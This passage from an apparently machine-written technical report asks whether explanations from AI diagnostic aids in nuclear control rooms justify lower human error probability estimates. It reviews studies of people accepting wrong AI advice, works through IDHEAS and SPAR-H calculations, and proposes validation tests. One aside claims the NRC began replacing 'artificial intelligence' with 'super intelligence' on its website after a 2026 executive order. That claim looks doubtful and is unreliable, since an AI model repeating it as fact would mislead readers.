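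All four explanations can support the same wrong diagnosis. In an earlier example, the level sensor was stuck at 49 percent, so the level control kept adding 90 gallons a minute even though there was no leak. A network that never encountered a stuck sensor in training might report a leak. The similar case would be a leak, the confidence might again be 99.9 percent, and the rationale would correctly describe an abnormal make-up flow. The importance chart would have only one bar, because the flows into and out of the demineralizers match. The missing second bar is the best clue, but an operator would have to know that a real leak produces two. A crew could easily take the four explanations as independent evidence, although they all come from one model and one set of readings.

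### Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

An explanation can make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. The next table shows how an average can hide the increase in accepted wrong advice. It assumes that the model gets 950 of 1,000 diagnoses right and that a crew that rejects a wrong diagnosis then responds correctly.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
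|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses the crew accepts | 855 of 950 (90%) | 931 of 950 (98%) |
| Wrong diagnoses the crew rejects | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Correct responses overall | 885 (88.5%) | 946 (94.6%) |

Overall accuracy rises by six percentage points, yet the crew follows wrong advice 35 times instead of 20. In general, if the model is right in a share *a* of cases, average accuracy improves whenever

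a × (gain on correct advice) > (1 − a) × (loss on wrong advice)

A gain of 8 points when the model is right and a loss of 30 when it is wrong average out to a gain if the model is right more than 79 percent of the time. The loss is harder to see in the average when the model is more accurate.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A crew that rejects a correct diagnosis of a leak goes back to its ordinary procedure and may trip the reactor unnecessarily. If a crew accepts a wrong diagnosis, the real fault may continue to develop while the crew works on something else.

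*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on protecting drones from cyberattacks, has participants give an answer before and after seeing the model's. It measures how often participants who start out wrong switch when the model is right, and how often those who start out right keep their answer when the model is wrong. A fall in the second measure is a warning sign of overreliance. But asking for an initial answer may itself make participants more independent than a crew whose first view of the problem is the model's diagnosis.

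Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for these measures. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy, in one session with explanations and one without. Explanations raised performance and trust. The agent's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust, so one could not have used the ratings to identify the unreliable agent. With about ten people at each level of accuracy, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on trust. Skraaning and colleagues also point out that trust has many sources unrelated to how much a system discloses.

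Explanations can also get similar helpfulness ratings even when one kind misleads people more often. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people looked at product images with a model's verdict and explanation, then reported whether the verdict seemed correct and whether the explanation was helpful. The researchers called an explanation misleading if a participant found it helpful but reached the wrong conclusion. One system made its prediction from the same human-readable concepts that it displayed, while the other put its explanation into words afterward. Participants found the two helpful or partly helpful about equally often (84.2 and 81.7 percent of the time, respectively), but the second was more likely to mislead them.

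### Recent studies in control rooms and process plants

The process-control study *Managing the unexpected* tested 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and the researchers analyzed data from 87 of them. Participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with one of four levels of support. The most relevant comparison is between two groups of 21 that both had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI system that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps.

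The AI group reacted and recovered faster in two scenarios in which the pressure in a storage tank was falling. In the harder of these, it also adjusted the pump more accurately and had safer outcomes. People were busiest in the third scenario, in which a reactor was at risk of overheating amid a flood of alarms. The only significant difference there was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

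Error rates did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios (p = 1, 1 and 0.18), but the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence that the AI didn't prevent errors. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20 to 10 percent would have required about 200 people in each group. The experiment also compared AI support with no AI support, not explained advice with unexplained advice, and the four groups did not differ in whether the advice was right. It therefore can't show how people would respond to a convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

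The nuclear studies are mostly about software. Cho and Lee have designed a display but not yet tested it with operators. It shows the most likely diagnosis in a yellow panel, which operators can select to see the alternatives and their confidence figures. A crew in a hurry might never look at the alternatives. A table shows which entry conditions for the recommended procedure are true, with readings the crew can check. Warnings about faulty sensors appear only when the software finds a fault, so the absence of a warning could mean that the sensors are healthy or that the software missed a problem.

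*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system that helps operators follow procedures on screen. The system estimates the probability of human error while an operator works, using methods based on IDHEAS. If the risk is high, it can only make suggestions, and a person must approve each one. Xiao and colleagues report recruiting three graduate students but later refer to six participants. Sessions of 20 to 40 minutes reportedly produced about three hours of data, which fits six people better than three.

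Xiao and colleagues compared the system's predictions with the students' recorded actions and workload ratings, and reported a close match. They did not test whether the advice improved anyone's decisions. Requiring people to approve the system's suggestions protects the plant only if they reject the bad ones, and whether they do remains untested.

Two other projects tested only what a language model could do. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (2025) reports one experiment on correcting an abnormal boron concentration and another on writing a new procedure. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave instructions for bringing a simulated test facility from idle to power and flagged impossible readings such as negative flows. The researchers concluded that such a model can improve operators' decisions,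 but their case study evaluated only the model's output. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4o, but they still make mistakes, and neither project tested how operators would handle such mistakes.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examined explanations that were well written but wrong. It assumed that they would mislead an operator, but acknowledges that it did not test this assumption on people.

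### Experiments that included wrong advice

The most informative recent experiment comes from hospital care. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed 10 historical patient cases, rating their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They saw the patient's data alone, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both. The annotations served as the explanation.

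*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone also improved and worsened performance, but by less.

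The misleading predictions did the most damage on cases that participants would otherwise have handled easily. In a control room, an operator who would normally recognize a stuck level sensor might miss it after seeing a 99.9 percent probability of a leak. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the annotations had little influence even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". A display that shows the evidence without a prominent prediction might therefore do less harm when the model is wrong but also help less when it is right.

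Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a similar imbalance among 111 medical students. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients with no help, with reliable help from a language model, or with authoritative-sounding but flawed help, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. The flawed explanations reduced accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. No group received the model's answers without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it supports.

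Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment with more than 1,500 people that explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to that result.

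The later studies add detail missing from the meta-analysis's averages. The experiment by Morey and colleagues shows that the same display can help or harm, depending on the model's accuracy in a particular case. It also suggests that an explanation may have little influence once people have seen a verdict. Other experiments have found conditions in which explanations help people reject wrong advice.

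### When explanations help

In one experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers inspected products using a model's predictions, either with or without explanations. Workers found 93.0 percent of the defects with explanations and 82.0 percent without. Those given explanations also followed correct predictions more often (98.6 percent of the time, compared with 93.5) and overruled 96.9 percent of the wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of them did better than the model alone, contrary to the average result in the 2024 meta-analysis.

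One likely reason is that the workers could check the advice immediately. If an explanation points to a scratch, a worker can look for it. The nurses had to judge whether a patient would soon need emergency care, which they could not confirm from anything on the screen. The workers were also experienced in the task, while most participants in the nursing study were students.

The leak falls between these two cases. An operator can check the diagnosis by comparing the flow meters on either side of the demineralizers. If the stuck sensor were the real cause, the meters would match, and the operator would have good reason to reject the diagnosis. This check works less well early in a leak. If each meter has an independent error of about 2 gallons a minute, the difference between them has an error of about 3, so a leak of 15 gallons a minute would be clear but one of 2 would not.

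Detailed explanations may be most useful when the diagnosis is uncertain. In a second spacecraft experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared rough descriptions of likelihood with numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Participants did worse on uncertain faults, but the detailed version was particularly effective at improving their performance on them. However, longer explanations led to slower responses and lower satisfaction in a 2018 experiment with 100 people, described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. One compromise would be to show the flow comparison first and let operators open the rest when several faults seem plausible.

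No explanation format is likely to be best for everyone. Casolin (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, reports an experiment with 274 people who received explanations based on features, examples or both. The effect on their reliance on the AI varied with how complex the task was and how well they did it themselves.

Expertise also partly protects people from wrong explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used a skin-diagnosis tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Wrong explanations were much less persuasive to people with clinical training, but still had some effect. DHInsights, apparently describing the same study, reports that explanations did not necessarily make physicians more accurate but did bring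 their confidence closer to their accuracy. A crew whose confidence matched its accuracy would at least know when to look for more evidence.

Morey and colleagues are more skeptical, and write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. This is compatible with a large gap between the public and physicians, because such a gap does not mean that a nurse with ten years of experience will do better than one with five. Licensed operators know their plant well, which should help them check a model's diagnosis. But a model would be most useful for rare faults, which few operators have much experience with.

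Training crews on the model's failures could make up for some of that missing experience, though there is less direct evidence for this than for explanations that people can check. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2019 study of 25 people that found people understand a model better when its errors are less random and when the boundary between its successes and failures is simpler. A crew could learn and practice a rule such as "don't trust a leak diagnosis if the demineralizer flows match", but it could do little to prepare for errors with no recognizable pattern. Instructors would also need to include wrong diagnoses in simulator sessions, since crews that see only correct ones would learn to accept whatever the model reports.

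Another option is to make the advice harder to accept without thinking. The Korean proposal on overreliance, listed in a Halden meeting program published by IFE, calls for "deliberate cognitive friction". The crew could, for example, record its own diagnosis before seeing the model's. That would preserve an independent judgment to compare with the advice, but it would take time. In the earlier leak calculation, a delay of about a minute was enough to cancel the benefit of better understanding.

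## Whether explainability can lower an error estimate

Explanations sometimes help people use a model's advice well, but an analyst needs more than that to lower a human error probability (HEP). The argument for credit runs as follows:

1. Explanations let operators predict what the model will do or see how it can fail.
2. The model is then no longer opaque, so the analyst can remove one or both of the opacity attributes in IDHEAS: SIC3, for systems too complex or opaque to predict, and SIC4, for failure modes that personnel can't see.
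3. The HEP therefore falls, by up to a factor of three for errors of understanding.

### Can operators predict the model?

An explanation can help operators predict what a model will report if the model is as simple as the leak detector described earlier, which subtracts one flow from another. A post hoc explanation of a neural network helps much less, because it accounts for only one output that the network has already produced. An operator who has read why the network reported a leak today may not know what it would report tomorrow if the level sensor failed.

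*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that operators can memorize the logic circuits of their present equipment and readily notice when one malfunctions. A chart of the readings that influenced a neural network's output does not give operators that level of understanding of the network.

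A supporter of credit can reply that the standard is too high. A supervisor can't predict everything a colleague will conclude, but may know that the colleague is weak on electrical faults and check those diagnoses more carefully. A crew might likewise need to know only that the network was never trained on a stuck sensor. This is a good argument for removing SIC4. However, the crew would learn about that limit from the developer's tests and the crew's own training, because an explanation of one diagnosis seldom includes it.

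Researchers could test predictability directly by showing operators new sets of readings and asking what the model will report. For SIC4, they would also have to ask whether the report will be right, and score the answers separately for cases where the model fails. Otherwise, if the model is right 98 percent of the time, an operator who always expects it to be right will score 98 percent without recognizing any failures.

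### Which system becomes transparent

Two systems could be opaque during the masked leak, the level control and the diagnostic model. Suppose that the crew understands the level control well, so the estimate for misunderstanding the leak starts at 0.0165, as in the earlier calculation. The plant then installs an opaque model, and the analyst adds SIC3 and SIC4:

| Control room | Estimate for understanding |
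|---|---|
| No diagnostic model | 0.0165 |
| Opaque model | 0.0496 |
| The same model with successful explanations | 0.0165 |

The vendor could truthfully claim that explanations cut the estimate by two thirds, because they removed a penalty that came with the model. The estimate is no lower than before the plant bought the model, though the table leaves out any benefit of the advice itself. An analyst should therefore compare the explained model with the existing control room as well as with an unexplained model.

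The vendor has a better case if the explanation also shows what the level control is doing, for example through a written rationale that compares the make-up flow of 90 gallons a minute with the usual 3. If the analyst had already documented the level control as opaque, removing the penalty for opacity would be a real improvement on the existing control room. But a plain display of the two flow rates might justify the same credit without relying on a neural network that could be wrong.

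### Whether fewer errors follow

The last step in IDHEAS is arithmetic, so removing an attribute can't raise the estimate. In a real control room, however, an explanation can persuade a crew to accept a wrong diagnosis. The NRC's manual has values that an analyst could use for that case. A bias toward the wrong strategy, or a mismatched mental model, has a base probability of 0.026 for understanding and the same for decisionmaking. Misleading key information has a base probability of 0.3 for each.

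Neither value depends on how convincing the misleading information is. If an explanation led twice as many crews to accept a wrong diagnosis, the estimate would not change unless the analyst replaced the published value with one measured in a test.

Operators can usually detect a faulty gauge by comparing it with another one. They have no such routine check on a neural network unless designers provide one, such as the flow meters on either side of the demineralizers. This difference weakens a possible argument for lowering error estimates for explainability, which is that analysts assume good instruments help even though every instrument is sometimes wrong.

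The manual offers a way to handle this disagreement, since it lets analysts model one human action as two or more events when the circumstances differ enough to matter. They could estimate one HEP for correct advice and another for wrong advice, then weight them by how often each kind of advice occurs. An explanation might lower the HEP for correct advice and raise the HEP for wrong advice.

The size of any credit for explainability would still be uncertain. In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) built a simplified version of the IDHEAS formula and invented 21 data entries that resembled the NRC's database. Where fewer than three entries supported a factor's state, the 95th percentile of the human error probability could be 5 to 10 times the 5th percentile.

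A weight with no data was initially assumed to be equally likely to take any value from 1 to 5. If no other attribute applies, removing one with such a weight could divide the human error probability by anything from 1 to 5. The published transparency weights have little more support, since only one comparative experiment in the draft database bears on them. Uncertainty in the base probability matters less for the credit given to a change, because the same base appears in the estimates before and after it.

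### Four routes to a lower estimate

An explanation could affect parts of the calculation other than opacity, and each would need its own evidence.

| Route | Evidence that would justify it | Risk of double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an opacity attribute | Operators predict the model's output and recognize its failures in new cases | The analyst also credits better information or a better interface for the same disclosure |
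| Ease task complexity | Crews diagnose the fault more accurately with explained advice than with the same advice unexplained | The analyst also removes opacity that caused the complexity |
| Help the crew recover | Crews that start with a wrong diagnosis abandon it in time because of a new cue | The same explanation has already lowered the chance of the first error |
| Shorten the response | Crews reach the correct action sooner, including the time they spend reading | The analyst also reduces the penalty for time pressure |

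Explainability could lower the error estimate most by reducing complexity. During the masked leak, the high make-up flow indicates a loss of coolant, while the steady level indicates that nothing is wrong. An analyst might record these as conflicting symptoms, for which the base error probability for understanding is 0.1. If an explanation reconciled them, the task would require only a high level of comprehension, which has a base probability of 0.01. With the leak's unpredictable dynamics included, the estimate would fall from 0.106 to 0.0165, a more than sixfold reduction.

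If the analyst had also recorded both opacity attributes, the estimate would start at 0.318 and fall by a factor of 19. Recording them would probably count one problem twice, since the symptoms seem to conflict mainly because the crew doesn't understand how the level control hides a leak.

An explanation can also add complexity. IDHEAS assigns a base error probability of 0.01 when operators have to interpret fewer than 11 messages and 0.05 when they have 11 to 15. If a crew already has nine alarms and indications to interpret, four more panels of explanation would bring the total to 13 and raise the base probability fivefold. An analyst who lowers the estimate because an explanation makes diagnosis clearer should also account for the messages it adds.

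For recovery, the explanation has to give the crew a new, independent cue after the first mistake. If such a cue led half the crews to correct their diagnosis in time, the recovery factor would be 2.

Analysts can credit both faster and more accurate responses, because these lower separate terms of the HEP. But they would count the same saved minutes twice if they also used them to reduce the time-pressure factor. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar rule for SPAR-H, an older and simpler NRC method. If a task takes longer only because it is complex, analysts should penalize either the complexity or the shortage of time. They may count both only if each affects performance separately.

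Explanations inside a computerized procedure raise another problem, because they could count as part of the interface, the procedure or both. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied 59 reported events at Chinese plants. The odds of a departure from procedure were 2.35 times as high in events with an interface problem. The researchers propose a combined factor for interface and procedure.

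The ratio suggests that the two factors are hard to separate, but it does not measure how often interface problems cause errors in ordinary operation, because all 59 cases were reported events. An analyst should claim only one credit for an explanation built into a procedure unless a test shows two distinct effects.

### SPAR-H's reward for a good interface

SPAR-H allows a kind of credit that IDHEAS does not. It starts from a nominal HEP, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, and multiplies it by values for eight factors. Boring and Blackman, writing about the origins of these multipliers, note that some of them represent enhanced performance. The worksheets in the 2005 SPAR-H manual give these values for the interface:

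| Interface | SPAR-H multiplier | HEP for diagnosis, other factors nominal | Nearest treatment in IDHEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.005 | No impact (weight of 1) |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 | No impact (weight of 1) |
| Poor | 10 | 0.1 | A weight for each specific defect |
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 0.5 | A base of up to 0.3 for poor information |

A designer could argue that SPAR-H is more realistic, because displays surely differ in quality even when none is defective. An advantage of IDHEAS is that an analyst has to identify a specific problem that the new display removes, and can't halve the estimate just by judging the display to be good.

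Whaley and colleagues limit when a good interface can lower a SPAR-H error estimate. Analysts should depart from the nominal value only when they have enough information and the factor significantly affects the action. An ordinary control room counts as nominal even if it is not intuitive, because trained crews can use it effectively. To be rated good, an interface has to reduce the opportunities for error, for example with displays that are easy to see, use and understand. An explanation could meet that requirement when the model is right.

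SPAR-H also multiplies the HEP for diagnosis by 0.1 when the diagnosis is obvious. Whaley and colleagues count a diagnosis as obvious only if there is a single, fairly simple event, the indications are clear and unambiguous, and the operators have met the situation before, at least in training. Their example is an uncomplicated turbine trip that sets off several consistent alarms. A masked leak would not normally qualify, and a 99.9 percent confidence figure from a model using the same readings would not make the indications clear.

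Applying these multipliers loosely can greatly reduce an estimate. If an analyst decides that a single display explaining a diagnosis makes the interface good (0.5), the fault obvious (0.1) and the available time more than sufficient (0.1), the HEP for diagnosis would fall from 0.01 to 0.00005, a 200-fold reduction.

The table's last row matters too. An explained diagnosis might be a good interface when it is right and a misleading one when it is wrong. If it is wrong 2 percent of the time, the combined HEP is

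0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0149

That is about 50 percent higher than the nominal 0.01 for a control room with no model. With these values, the model would have to be wrong less than about 1 percent of the time to bring the estimate below 0.01. The calculation is crude, because crews will reject some wrong diagnoses that an analyst would call misleading, but the usual multiplier of 0.5 doesn't account for wrong advice at all.

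### When wrong advice cancels the gain

The same trade-off can be worked out for explanations alone. Suppose that they cut the HEP from 0.003 to 0.001 when the model's advice is right, and that the advice is wrong 2 percent of the time. These HEPs match the IDHEAS minimum for understanding with and without the two opacity attributes. The average gain from correct advice is

0.98 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.00196

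If explanations raise the crew's failure probability by *d* when the advice is wrong, the average loss is 0.02 × *d*. This loss equals the average benefit of 0.00196 when *d* = 0.00196 ÷ 0.02 = 0.098, so an increase of about 10 percentage points in the wrong-advice cases cancels the whole benefit.

To see the effect on the overall HEP, suppose that crews without explanations fail 30 percent of the time when the advice is wrong, in line with the IDHEAS value for misleading information. Their overall HEP is 0.98 × 0.003 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.00894. With explanations, it depends mostly on what happens in those few cases:

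| Failure probability with explained wrong advice | Overall HEP | Change from unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00498 | 44% lower |
| 30% | 0.00698 | 22% lower |
| 35% | 0.00798 | 11% lower |
| 39.8% | 0.00894 | None |
| 50% | 0.01098 | 23% higher |

If explanations cut the HEP by two thirds when the model is right, the overall HEP falls by only 22 percent, even if they do no harm when the model is wrong, because wrong advice accounts for two thirds of the failures that occur without explanations. A designer could therefore gain as much by helping crews reject wrong advice 10 percentage points more often as by cutting their errors by two thirds when the advice is correct.

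The threshold also depends on how often the model is wrong:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Increase in failures that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39.8 percentage points |
| 1% | 19.8 |
| 2% | 9.8 |
| 5% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 |

The relevant error rate is the network's rate in the scenario being modeled. A network that is wrong in 2 percent of all cases might be wrong in 20 percent of those that combine a leak with a faulty sensor. An increase of less than 1 percentage point would then be enough to cancel the gain. Risk models contain many such unusual combinations, and the networks' training data probably includes few of them.

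No experiment has measured this increase with licensed nuclear operators. A crew with flow meters on both sides of the demineralizers could check the advice and might do well, as the factory workers did in the earlier experiment. For faults that the crew can't check, a rise of 10 percentage points is quite plausible, given how persuasive wrong explanations have been in other experiments.

The calculation also leaves out new kinds of failure. A crew that believes a false report of a leak might isolate working equipment, and the original risk model may not include that action. The analyst would have to add it as a separate event, even if the HEP for handling a real leak had fallen.

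### What regulators had said by late 2026

US and allied regulators have discussed explanations and human oversight, but have published no rule for crediting explanations in a HEP. According to a page that the NRC updated in November 2026, its review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides found the present framework generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that may need clarification or guidance. (After an executive order in September 2026, the agency began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", on its website, as NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains.)

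The NRC's review, published in October 2024, identified possible gaps in 71 of the guides. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight categories of gap, with training and human-factors engineering under "miscellaneous". The NRC's working group preferred guidance for particular uses and considered new regulations one of the less desirable options. It also acknowledged that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers would find it hard to judge whether an application was complete. A vendor seeking credit for explanations would face that difficulty.

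The joint paper by the Canadian, British and US regulators includes a similar example, an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. The regulators knew of no standards specific to such a system. They suggest that the plant identify the existing standards for control rooms and software, find where those do not fit, and manage the remaining risk. The paper is not a requirement or official guidance.

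The regulators warn that operators may second-guess sound advice from AI, or trust the system so completely that they no longer check it effectively. Explanations could reduce second-guessing but make excessive trust worse. The regulators suggest showing the system's uncertainty and adding alarms for questionable performance, and they want training to cover how to identify AI failures and intervene.

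They also wrote that no method then existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is a serious obstacle to credit, because the break-even calculation needs the share of advice that is wrong. A developer can measure that share on test cases, but the result may not hold for faults they leave out. CNSC, ONR and NRC doubt that testing alone could provide significant assurance for most AI systems, because these systems have too many possible internal states.

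They prefer a separate, simpler system that limits the harm when AI fails. Participants in an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reached similar conclusions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. They recommended checking data independently and setting tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on. Such boundaries might support a lower HEP better than explanations do, since a model that gives no diagnosis outside those conditions gives wrong advice less often.

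Human-factors review is a separate process. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing human-factors engineering programs, calls for tests of the complete control-room design with crews in realistic scenarios. Passing shows that the crews met criteria set in advance, but it doesn't establish a low human error probability, because a handful of successes is too few to rule out a substantial chance of failure.

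A regulator may have good reasons to require explanations even if they don't reduce operator error. Engineers may need them to find faults in the model, investigators to reconstruct an event, and instructors to teach the model's limits. Meeting the requirement would not by itself justify a lower human error probability (HEP). Similarly, the worksheet in the IDHEAS manual lets analysts assume that the control-room interface has "no impact" because its design complies with regulations. The interface then gets a weight of 1, which leaves the HEP unchanged.

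### A validation test that could support credit

A plant could seek stronger evidence by testing licensed crews with no model, with the model's diagnosis alone, and with the diagnosis and an explanation. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation, and comparing each with the no-model condition shows whether the plant should install the system.

The scenarios would have to include wrong advice. For the leak, they might be:

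| Plant condition | Model's advice | What the scenario tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leak at a demineralizer, masked by the level control | Correct | Whether explanations reduce errors or save time |
| Level sensor stuck, no leak | Wrongly reports a leak | Whether crews compare the flow meters and reject the advice |
| Fault missing from the training data | Wrongly reports the most similar known fault | Whether crews recognize a failure they have not practiced |
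| Masked leak, model switched off | None | Whether crews can still diagnose the leak themselves |

Researchers would score whether the crew isolated the leak or tripped the reactor before the pumps were in danger, because not doing so is the failure in the risk model. They would also record whether the crew accepted the advice, how long it took, and whether it corrected an early mistake. In some separate short cases, they could ask operators to predict the model's advice before revealing it, which would provide evidence for removing SIC3 or SIC4.

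If only 2 percent of the test cases had wrong advice, researchers would see about one in every 50 runs. They should include more such cases, analyze them separately, and then weight the results by how often the model is expected to be wrong in the plant. But crews that get a wrong diagnosis in every other scenario will soon distrust every diagnosis, so each crew should work through many correct ones first and get only one or two wrong ones.

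The plant should set the pass mark before the test begins. With the figures above, explanations would pass if they raised the failure rate under wrong advice by less than 9.8 percentage points. If the true failure rate were 30 percent with either display, a one-sided 5 percent test would need about 270 independent trials per display to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase that large. Few plants could run that many in a full-scope simulator. A more realistic program would use short diagnostic tasks with many operators, then enough full crew scenarios to see whether the pattern changes.

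Measuring the gain from correct advice would be harder still. Detecting a fall from 0.003 to 0.001 would take about 7,800 trials with each display, so the test could not confirm this threefold reduction, and the analyst would have to rely on the IDHEAS weights for it. The test could still show that operators understand the model and that explanations don't cause too much harm when the model fails.

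Any credit should apply only to the version of the model that the crews used. The three regulators warn that earlier checks can quickly become obsolete when an AI system changes in response to new data. An update can make the model more accurate without making the plant safer. Suppose the old model gives wrong advice 2 percent of the time and crews fail in 30 percent of those cases. The new model would be wrong 1 percent of the time, but crews would fail in 60 percent of those cases because its errors are unfamiliar. Wrong advice would then contribute 0.006 to the HEP both before and after the update.

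The plant should keep a fixed set of test cases, including faults that the old model misdiagnosed, and run them on every new version. Engineers would compare the diagnoses, explanations and confidence figures between versions. If an update changed only response speed, the earlier crew results might still apply. If the new version misdiagnosed different faults or changed the readings that operators had learned to check, the plant would have to retrain crews and repeat the scenarios in which the system gives wrong advice. Until the crews pass, the analyst should remove the credit for explainability from the human error probability (HEP), and raise the HEP further if the new errors are harder to catch.
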